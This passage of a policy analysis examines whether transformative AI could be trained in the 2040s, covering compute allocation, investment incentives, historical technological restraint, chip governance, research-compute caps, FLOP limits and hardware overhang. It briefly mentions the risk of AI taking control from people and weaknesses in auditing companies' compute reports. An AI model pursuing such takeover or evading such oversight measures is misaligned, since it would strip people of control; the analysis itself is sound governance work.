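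Developers responded to the shortage partly by rationing. Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding agent reached four million weekly developers, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Different uses of inference therefore compete with each other as well as with research, so a shortage doesn't automatically take chips away from training.

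The shortage may not last either. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run top-tier agents for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. The United States has about 100 million people in office and professional jobs. If just 20 percent of that hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas on recent trends the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

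At current prices, earning that trillion would take 4 to 8 percent of the hardware. Prices have been falling quickly, so the real share would be higher, but developers could still end up with far more chips than customers need. That would leave them plenty of chips for large training runs but less revenue to pay for them.

### What inference gives back to training

Serving customers brings in money that a developer can spend on more chips. Suppose two developers each start with 100 units of computing, each unit used for customers earns enough to buy three units the next year, and neither developer has other income. One gives 80 percent of its computing to research and the other gives 40 percent.

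| Year | 80% to research: total computing | 80% to research: research | 40% to research: total computing | 40% to research: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 180 | 72 |
| 3 | 36 | 29 | 324 | 130 |

The second developer does less research in the first year and more in every later year. By the end of the third year, it has done 242 units of research, compared with 157 for the first developer. Real developers also pay staff and raise money from investors, so the effect is weaker for them.

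Anthropic's accounts suggest that the effect is real, though. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Customers had therefore paid for most of its computing up to then. They will have to keep paying, because Anthropic has committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on future computing by Forlini's count and roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's.

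This kind of growth has a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow hardly any faster than world capacity, and more money from customers would help only if it led manufacturers to build more factories. Any gain from a rising share will probably end before the 2040s.

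Inference also produces training material. Generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 percent as much compute as its initial training, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but only because someone had already trained and run the larger one. Reinforcement learning generates text too, so someone who saw only that a chip was producing text couldn't tell whether it was serving a customer or helping to train the next model.

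Developers also run models to do research. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, which he calls a best guess, the leading developer uses 22 percent of its computing power to generate synthetic data and 6 percent to run AI researchers. Serving customers takes 13 percent, so the developer uses about twice as much inference for its own work as it sells. Dean gives AI researchers a small share because they also need chips for experiments, which get 35 percent. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this need as the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more hardware.

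### When serving customers causes a delay

Serving customers delays a transformative system if a developer already knows what to train, can't get more chips in time and doesn't need the revenue. Chips used to serve customers are then unavailable for the training run. The delay is shorter when effective compute grows faster. In the middle case for the 2040s, it grows about 1.9-fold a year, so a developer that gives the run half of the planned chips would need about another year to reach the same effective compute. With a tenth of the chips, it would need nearly four more years. At the 10.7-fold annual growth of the early 2020s, a developer using a tenth of the chips would have needed only about one more year.

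The chance that supply meets the need in 2045 is 89 percent if a developer uses a whole $140 billion system for one run, 82 percent if the run gets a tenth of that system, and 71 percent if it gets a hundredth. These reductions are moderate because Barnett's estimate of the requirement is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If supply could only just meet the true requirement, the division of chips could determine whether the run succeeded.

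Serving customers brings a transformative system closer if the revenue buys chips that investors wouldn't have paid for, or if the work provides useful training data or research. The first condition matters especially in Nesov's scenario, where budgets stop growing around 2028 because AI earns too little. More paying customers in the 2030s would then mean a larger fleet in the 2040s. The developer would have more chips available for a training run, though it would still have to take some of them away from customers for several months.

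Chips may also become harder to switch between training and inference. Dean expected developers to buy chips designed for inference. If such chips are poor at training, the largest possible training run in 2045 would be smaller than the fleet's total speed suggests. A developer would then have to decide years in advance, when ordering the hardware, how large a training run it wanted to be able to do.

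## Whether an actor with the means would choose to do it

A developer that could afford to train a transformative system in the 2040s would probably do so if each larger model kept earning more than the last, or if attempts became so cheap that failure hardly mattered. Being able to afford it is much weaker evidence that a developer would do it if the final step required a large investment that few people expected to pay off, because investors could pull out first.

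### What the step from "can" to "will" needs

Premise 4 holds if at least one actor meets all of these conditions at the same time:

1. It has the means.
2. It believes the attempt has a reasonable chance of working.
3. It expects a better return than it would get from using the same resources for something else.
4. No prohibition effectively stops it.

An actor may choose not to train a transformative model, or may lack the chips to do it even when the world as a whole has enough. If such a model had required 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the start of 2026, all the world's AI chips together could have trained it in five months, but no single developer had enough chips to do it in that time.

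An actor with the means might also not try because it doubts that an attempt would succeed. In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal described a survey of experts who had worked in AI for at least 20 years. They thought their fields had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level AI in that time. At that pace, human-level AI was 300 to 400 years away, and a rich funder who trusted the experts had no reason to pay for an attempt.

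An actor with the means may choose another option because it looks better, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 earlier instead of doing a larger training run. Prohibition can also be a deterrent. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reports that banks were holding back loans for data centres in Asia because new American restrictions on AI chips might affect their clients.

Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because they have different values, constraints and tolerance for risk. But premise 4 requires only one willing actor, so it is false only if every actor with the means doesn't meet at least one of the other conditions.

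### The size of the prize

An actor interested only in the expected return would go ahead if

p × V > K,

where p is the chance that the attempt works, V is what the actor would gain from success, and K is the cost, including the profit it gives up by not using the chips for something else. For a $140 billion training system and a 5 percent chance of success, V has to be more than $2.8 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*. A developer whose AI could do all of that work would need to keep less than 6 percent of one year's wages to justify the attempt.

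The calculation leaves out the risk of ruin. A company that would go bankrupt if the attempt failed may refuse a bet that is good on average. The calculation also assumes the developer can keep some of the gains, which competitors with similar models could prevent by cutting prices.

A company could build transformative AI without setting out to. It can train a somewhat larger model because it expects to sell it, then do the same a year or two later. If every step pays for itself, some company eventually passes the threshold without having known where it was. This is the strongest reason to expect premise 4 to hold, since it requires only ordinary commercial motives.

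Rivalry adds another motive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories whose AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first to succeed has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy what all three have at stake.

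At the speed Gan assumes for the race, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by 0.083. Waiting a month reduces the prize's value to a laboratory by 0.25 percent. Because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, it would accept the delay if the hazard fell by more than three times 0.25 percent, or 0.0075. The actual reduction is about eleven times that, so impatience and shared danger alone can't explain why the laboratories hurry. They must also fear losing to a rival. In this example they finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

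Gan chose the racing speed first and then worked out how strong the rivalry had to be to produce it, so the model doesn't show that real laboratories would race. The laboratories in the model also gain nothing from serving customers, which removes the main competing use of their chips. They all reach the goal even under the common rule. The model is therefore about how fast laboratories would go, and offers little evidence on whether they would refuse altogether.

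### As costs fall, more actors have to hold back

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More actors can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect), and every actor gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). In the paper's example of falling costs, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

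The table applies the access effect to a training system that costs $140 billion in 2028. The first two cost columns show what the same computing power would cost later. The last shows the cost of reaching the same performance if algorithms also improved 1.34-fold a year, as in the middle case for the 2040s.

| Year | Price-performance up 1.1-fold a year | Price-performance up 1.4-fold a year | 1.4-fold, with better algorithms |
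|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $140 billion | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| 2035 | $72 billion | $13 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2040 | $45 billion | $2.5 billion | $74 million |
| 2045 | $28 billion | $460 million | $3 million |

These prices are for the whole system, but a 3.5-month run uses only about a tenth of a system's three-year life. Renting the 2045 equivalent might therefore cost around $45 million, without accounting for any algorithmic progress.

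The table includes a 1.1-fold column because the faster rate isn't guaranteed. Bergal estimated that the price-performance of ordinary processors improved about 1.4-fold a year for a long time, but only about 1.1-fold a year from around 2008. At the slower rate, only the largest companies and governments would be able to afford a system equal to the 2028 one, even in 2045.

The $460 million system matters because its owner could use the algorithms of 2045. If the 2028 run had failed to produce transformative AI, repeating it with the same methods would fail again at any price. With the 2045 algorithms, on Barnett's estimate of the requirement, a run of that size would have a 66 percent chance of being enough for transformative AI, or 45 percent if the 2028 run had fallen short for lack of computing power. Many companies could afford the attempt. They would also need less confidence that it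 would succeed, since a 1 percent chance of success would justify spending $460 million for a prize worth $46 billion.

The number of actors matters because every one of them has to hold back, year after year. Suppose each actor with the means has a 1 percent chance a year of going ahead, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does so is 26 percent with three actors, 63 percent with ten and almost 100 percent with a hundred. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that even if the leading developers recognized that a model was uncontrollable and didn't deploy it, the ability to create such models would still spread.

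The actors' decisions would be correlated. If a hundred companies all stay out because they rely on the same forecast that an attempt would fail, or because the same few banks refuse to lend, an attempt is little more likely than if there were only one company. Having many actors makes an attempt much more likely only if their reasons for holding back differ.

### Leaders also gain

Pilz and colleagues name the performance effect as a counterweight. In 2045, an actor that still spent $140 billion would get about 300 times as much computing power as the actor with the $460 million system. The largest investors would therefore usually reach a new capability first, and at that point only a few of them would be making the decision.

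A company behind the leaders also has little reason to spend $460 million on its own model if it can rent a better one from them. Smaller developers may specialize instead, as several did by building models that beat GPT-4 only in finance or coding. A smaller actor's choice is most likely to be decisive if the leaders have held back or refuse to sell what it wants.

According to Pilz and colleagues, smaller actors catch up where extra performance stops being useful, as it did for recognizing handwritten digits. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small advantage can be worth a great deal, so a leader has a reason to keep improving its models. Their basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that actors use only the models they train themselves. In practice, leaders have increased spending faster than others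 and can keep their best methods secret, which slows others' access to the same abilities. But a leader that publishes a finished model gives everyone access to its abilities immediately.

Wider access can also reduce the urge to race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so the effect would be weaker.

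The argument that falling costs will eventually lead someone to act depends on continued investment in advanced AI. Chips get cheaper because customers pay for new generations of them, and algorithms improve because developers pay for experiments. If everyone stopped investing in advanced AI, both trends would slow, and so would growth in the number of actors able to afford an attempt. The argument is strongest when a few leading developers decline to build a particular system while the rest of the industry keeps investing.

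### Investors may leave before the threshold

The step-by-step route to transformative AI requires each step to be profitable. Bergal argued in 2020 that AI progress needs steady funding, which depends on a steady flow of economic value, and that investment could dry up once AI had automated the small set of tasks that were easy for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same risk at a larger scale. It estimates that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Many companies are struggling to adopt AI, and if the investment doesn't produce revenue, developers may sharply reduce their spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that developers have to plan for extremely uncertain demand. They risk financial stress if they build too much and losing customers to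 competitors if they build too little. The risk of losing customers keeps some companies spending even when they doubt the forecasts.

The best-known models of AI progress mostly leave out whether an actor with enough computing power would choose to use it for transformative AI. Replying to questions about his 2023 model, Davidson acknowledged that it doesn't represent companies' incentives and that this was a significant weakness. The model assumes that spending rises faster once enough important actors "wake up" to AI's potential, without calculating how much investment would be profitable. He allowed that developers might struggle to capture the value they create and be unable to raise money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion. The hardware time for GPT-6 Astra's run cost around $550 million, so no known run has yet tested that limit. Cunningham and colleagues likewise leave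 modeling the decision to automate AI research to future work.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment from its expected benefits. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Epoch AI found that investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and that most of it would come before AI produced much value.

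With the default settings, the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho then changed two assumptions:

- Investors saw only a tenth of the effect of spending on research, because other companies would benefit from the results. This hardly changed the figure for 2025.
- Investors also thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, the two changes reduced investment to about 15 percent of world output.

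The second change adds uncertainty about whether a larger run would be enough. The planner considers several possible relations between training compute and automation, which all look the same at first. In some, progress then stops, and the planner can find out which relation is true only by paying for a larger run. A cautious planner therefore takes longer to get the evidence that would justify spending more.

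As a share of the world output that the model assumes, even the lower figure is about 20 times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, copy one another, or see something that the model gets wrong. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions.

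GATE is better evidence that the world as a whole could gain from huge investments than that any company would make them, because the model's planner counts every benefit while a company counts only what it can keep. The adjustment for shared benefits applies to research but not to chips, which may be why it changes the results so little. The model has no competing firms, so it can't show whether rivalry would speed up investment or destroy the profits that pay for it. It also assumes that enough computing power always leads to full automation, so no simulation includes the risk that the investment fails to produce it.

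*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) gives a different path, in which the best rate of AI investment falls and then rises. Research earns less as new ideas become harder to find, but automation spreads slowly and pays off later. On this view, a decline in investment in the 2030s wouldn't necessarily be permanent.

Falling costs can also help investors get through a period when larger models don't earn more. Suppose the largest profitable run uses a hundredth of the computing power that a transformative model needs. At first, the larger run would cost a hundred times as much, with no proven return. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, it would take about 14 years for the larger run to become as cheap as the profitable one originally was, or about seven if algorithms also improve 1.34-fold a year. A slump in the early 2030s could therefore delay an attempt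 into the 2040s without preventing it, provided other customers kept the chip industry going.

### How investors behaved in 2026

Companies were more willing to spend in 2026 than ever before. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter, a record and 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic's stock market listing in November was the largest on record.

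Borrowers had a harder time. Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. 정's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (2026) reports that at least 47 large American data centre projects were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval that year.

Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) says that some banks that had been lining up to fund AI deals only weeks before November had become reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from the largest technology companies. By December the French bank Société Générale was tightening its lending standards and turning down some deals, according to 金融界's *法兴银行预计数据中心建设热潮将降温 拟收紧贷款标准* (2026). The bank expected demand for loans to slow but remain high by historical standards.

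Higher financing costs had not yet stopped the most determined builders. 董 found in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that all four high-yield data centre bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. For some projects, financing costs were nearly high enough to make building unprofitable. Yet no major deal had collapsed, and one bond investor said that for many companies, getting capacity quickly mattered more than the cost of financing.

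Some of these delays happen because a project lacks the means, such as electricity or a permit, and others because someone chooses not to proceed, as when a bank refuses a loan because of the risk. The largest companies could keep spending because they had large incomes from other businesses, and the first to struggle were developers with weak credit or little experience. Tighter finance is therefore more likely to reduce the number of actors than to eliminate them all.

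The record spending is also weaker evidence for premise 4 than its size suggests, because it shows that companies will buy chips when they expect customers. If a slowdown made the 2040s matter, AI would have disappointed many of those customers for a decade, and a developer with enough computing power would have to decide whether to try again after its predecessors had failed.

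## Deliberate limits on how computing power is used

A society could have enough computing power for transformative AI in the 2040s and decide not to use it that way. People have held back from other valuable technologies for decades, but AI is harder to restrain because it keeps getting cheaper and one willing actor may be enough to build it. A limit that lasted into the 2040s would have to tighten as algorithms improved. As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on any common limit.

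### Valuable technologies that people left alone

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back from pursuing, contrary to the common assumption that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back. Grace also criticizes treating restraint as worthless unless it can last forever. A ten-year delay matters for a forecast about the 2040s even if someone eventually builds the system.

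Her research group, AI Impacts, later collected cases of this kind in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which an actor might have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of these cases, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from his work.

The first is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reduce global warming. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. They object that nobody has shown it to be safe, which is partly because nobody has been able to test it. Researchers avoided the subject for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006.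 Two years later, the number of papers had risen more than 20-fold. This shows that a norm within a small scientific community can hold back a technology worth trillions, and that one prestigious member can end the norm.

Nuclear power met resistance after companies had started building plants. Early plants got cheaper by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. From around 1970, public opposition and safety rules raised the cost of building American plants, eventually by a factor of ten. The high costs discouraged construction, which helped to sustain the restraint. Companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less about building cheaply. The restraint varied by country, with Italy banning nuclear power and France accepting it much more readily.

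Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. The first such trial for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. AI Impacts suggests one reason for the delay is that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. AI regulators might have the same incentive, which would make them cautious no matter how large the potential gain.

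### How far the precedents apply to AI

AI Impacts thinks the best reason to doubt these precedents is that it is unclear who could have profited from going ahead. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which no power company can sell, and Pfizer might have earned little extra from an earlier vaccine. AI developers can charge for the work their models do, so restraint would cost them more.

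Nuclear plants got more expensive under restraint, but computing would probably keep getting cheaper, so more actors could afford to build a transformative system (the access effect). AI could follow the path of nuclear power only if the restraint covered enough of the industry to slow improvements in chips and algorithms too.

Rivalry is another difference. A country that gave up nuclear power paid more for electricity, but it had little reason to fear that neighbours who kept it would become dominant. The fear of falling behind in AI depends partly on who leads. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated in August 2026 that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.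 These estimates support a short American slowdown in the late 2020s, but they are little guide to the 2040s, because a limit that depends on one country's lead can last only as long as that lead does.

A building site for a nuclear reactor is easy to recognize, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The general restraint on modifying humans survived a violation by a scientist in China, who edited the genes of babies and went to prison. Restraint on building transformative AI would fail if even one developer trained a transformative model. AI Impacts similarly notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

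### Why governments can control chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties:

- Others can detect it. Leading models need thousands of specialized chips in large data centres that draw a lot of electricity.
- Suppliers can withhold it. Chips are physical objects, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models.
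- Inspectors can count it, in chips or in FLOP.
- A few companies dominate its production, including those that design chips, make the most advanced equipment and run the factories.

These properties would weaken by the 2040s but not disappear. The $140 billion system of 2028 in the earlier examples would need about 7 gigawatts. If chip efficiency kept improving at the recent rate until it reached the limits of silicon around 2041, an equally fast system would need about 160 megawatts. Inspectors could still find it easily, but there might be hundreds of similar sites, and they would need to know what each one was doing.

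Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use this control to see who is developing AI, enforce rules, and steer the allocation of computing power to influence which AI systems people build, when they build them and who does it. A government could steer allocation by subsidizing beneficial uses, giving more countries access to chips or changing the overall pace of progress. Several countries could also pool their chips in one large AI project, which could make a transformative training run more likely because it could use far more computing power than any single company has.

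Moving chips to safety research doesn't necessarily slow AI down either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. If the extra chips for safety come from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule. If they come from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time. In a case where the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, taking chips from customers early on reduces it to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research reduced it by at most one more percentage point. A government could therefore adopt a strong safety policy that hardly affected when transformative AI arrived.

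Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling chips could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, so they recommend exempting small-scale computing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that computing power is already a contested subject because some countries restrict exports of important hardware to others.

### A cap on research computing

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, published the most concrete proposal so far for limiting how companies use their chips. It has two parts. Companies would first disclose what they use their computing power for, and they would then move some of it away from making AI more capable. As Larsen and Dean describe it, disclosure would work as follows:

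1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. It records the type of work, the user, the type of chip and the hours used, along with details such as the model and the data.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. They convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much computing power sat idle.
3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as not improving capabilities.
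4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Safety research that also makes AI more capable counts towards the capabilities total, as does any work for customers that a company later uses in training. In the proposal's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so it can keep earning money from its chips during the slowdown.

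Larsen and Dean argue that any policy that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. They think audited disclosure would strengthen nearly all such policies. Limits on computing power would require it, because otherwise a company could follow the rules on only some of its chips. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research.

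A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In Tadepalli's formula for research progress, cutting research computing from 64 to 15 percent of a company's total roughly halves the speed of progress, so a year's work would take about two years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published shortly before the proposal, forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human researchers during 2027. If that is right, halving the speed from January would delay this by up to about a year. The delay could be longer, because AI researchers also run on the capped chips, or shorter if companies now use less than 64 percent of their computing power for research.

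Larsen and Dean published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They think the basic disclosure procedure would be too weak to verify a slowdown when companies had strong reasons to misreport, though they estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. They also find it hard to define capabilities research precisely. Even if everything worked, they think one extra year would most likely be too little to stop AI taking control from people. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

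In August, the AI Futures Project had identified another weakness, which is that most of the delay from a constant percentage cap comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that delay later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. It therefore prefers to limit the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors, but such judgements are harder to make and easier for companies or governments to influence.

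Another proposal, a deployment lag, would let companies use a model for AI research only some months after training it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows progress immediately, while a lag has more effect once AI does most of the research. The think tank IFP proposes setting risk thresholds for automated research in advance and moving chips and staff to other work only if a company crosses one.

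A percentage cap would have only a modest effect on the 2040s, even if it were permanent. The permitted computing power grows along with the company's total, so the cap delays progress without stopping it. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lasting cut from 64 to 15 percent would make training runs 4.3 times smaller and eventually leave algorithms about four times less efficient, so effective compute would be about 17 times lower. At the slow growth rates of the middle case, this would delay progress by about four and a half years and reduce the chance that supply meets the need in 2045 from 89 to 80 percent.

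### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit in FLOP is stricter because it doesn't rise as companies buy more chips. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of FLOP, so the limit permits more capable models each year:

permitted effective compute = limit × gain from algorithms since the limit began.

The table applies this to a limit that takes effect in 2028 and caps each training run at 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's run.

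| Yearly algorithmic progress after 2028 | What the limit permits in 2045, in 2028 terms (FLOP) | Limit needed in 2045 to stay equally strict (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1.34-fold, as in the middle case | 1.4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 × 10^35 | 8 × 10^18 |

To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall by about a quarter each year in the middle case and by two-thirds at threefold progress. In the last row, it would eventually forbid a run that a single H100 could finish in just over two hours. Nobody could enforce that without monitoring ordinary computing, the kind of control Sastry and colleagues want to avoid. But progress that fast for so long is unlikely, and the limit itself might slow it by making large experiments impossible.

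By Barnett's estimate of the computing power required, a run limited to 10^27 FLOP would have a 19 percent chance of being enough for transformative AI in 2028 and a 44 percent chance in 2045. Without any limit, the chance for 2045 is 89 percent. An unchanged limit would still make a large difference in 2045 if everyone obeyed it, but it would permit much more than its creators intended.

SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for research on leading models. It would also impose a deployment lag. The text leaves the size of the cap and the length of the lag blank. Both rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but want to remove or revise that threshold. They think algorithms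 are probably improving so fast that a new model below the threshold can already beat larger models that are several months old.

A regulator could instead measure what models can do and tighten the limit when they improve faster than planned, as the AI Futures Project suggests. Training compute might still help regulators decide which models to examine first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a rough indicator of risk even without a formal threshold.

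### Whether unused hardware makes progress more sudden

Some opponents of limits argue that holding AI back would make later progress more dangerous. If chips kept improving during a pause, developers could do much larger training runs as soon as it ended. AI might then make several years' progress in a few months, leaving safety researchers and everyone else less time to adapt. These opponents think it is safer to keep using most of the available hardware for the best AI, so that no large overhang of unused computing power can build up.

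The size of the overhang depends on how fast hardware grows. At the mid-2020s growth rate of 3.55-fold a year, the next run after a five-year pause could be more than 500 times larger. At the 1.4-fold rate that Nesov expects after 2028, it would be only about five times larger. The objection is therefore much weaker for a pause in the 2040s, unless researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause.

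For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event caused a pause and better components then allowed rapid catching up. The only one he found was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and in the 1960s cars with newly available jet engines broke the record repeatedly. Even then, speeds didn't quite return to the earlier trend. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but that pause was caused by engineering difficulties rather than an outside event.

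Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back quickly. And if AI companies buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them.

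That last reason is weaker for the proposal by Larsen and Dean, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers. Lifting a 15 percent cap could more than quadruple research computing at once, about as much as it would grow in four years at Nesov's rate. The AI Futures Project calls computing power that an international agreement keeps out of capabilities research "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. The group has therefore proposed a system of "mutually assured compute destruction" for such agreements.

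The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a different reply in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. It argues that using all the hardware now wouldn't guarantee gradual progress, because intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be just capable enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and those could soon run a thousand faster and smarter AIs. And if training takes more computing power than running the finished model, finishing training frees enough hardware to run many copies.

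The second point fits the earlier estimate of about 160 million copies running on the chips from a 2045 training run. Racing ahead therefore doesn't remove the overhang, though a long pause could still make it larger. The website's main argument is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more powerful models sooner doesn't solve this. Someone who expects safety researchers to learn mainly from the most capable models will give more weight to the overhang objection.

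### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Political interest in slowing AI grew quickly during 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter that summer asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI.

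In November, France launched its own initiative, the Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents safe AI as a shared interest and responsibility. The text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, but also aims to encourage research, innovation and widespread use of AI.

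In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signers promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks a means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so even a strict text would not have bound the two leading countries.

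The American government also opposed strict regulation of AI, which makes a binding international limit unlikely in the near future. American policy could change several times before the 2040s, though. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks both Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to slow AI, with or without a deal with China. If they have no well-designed policy ready, he expects them to use blunt measures such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

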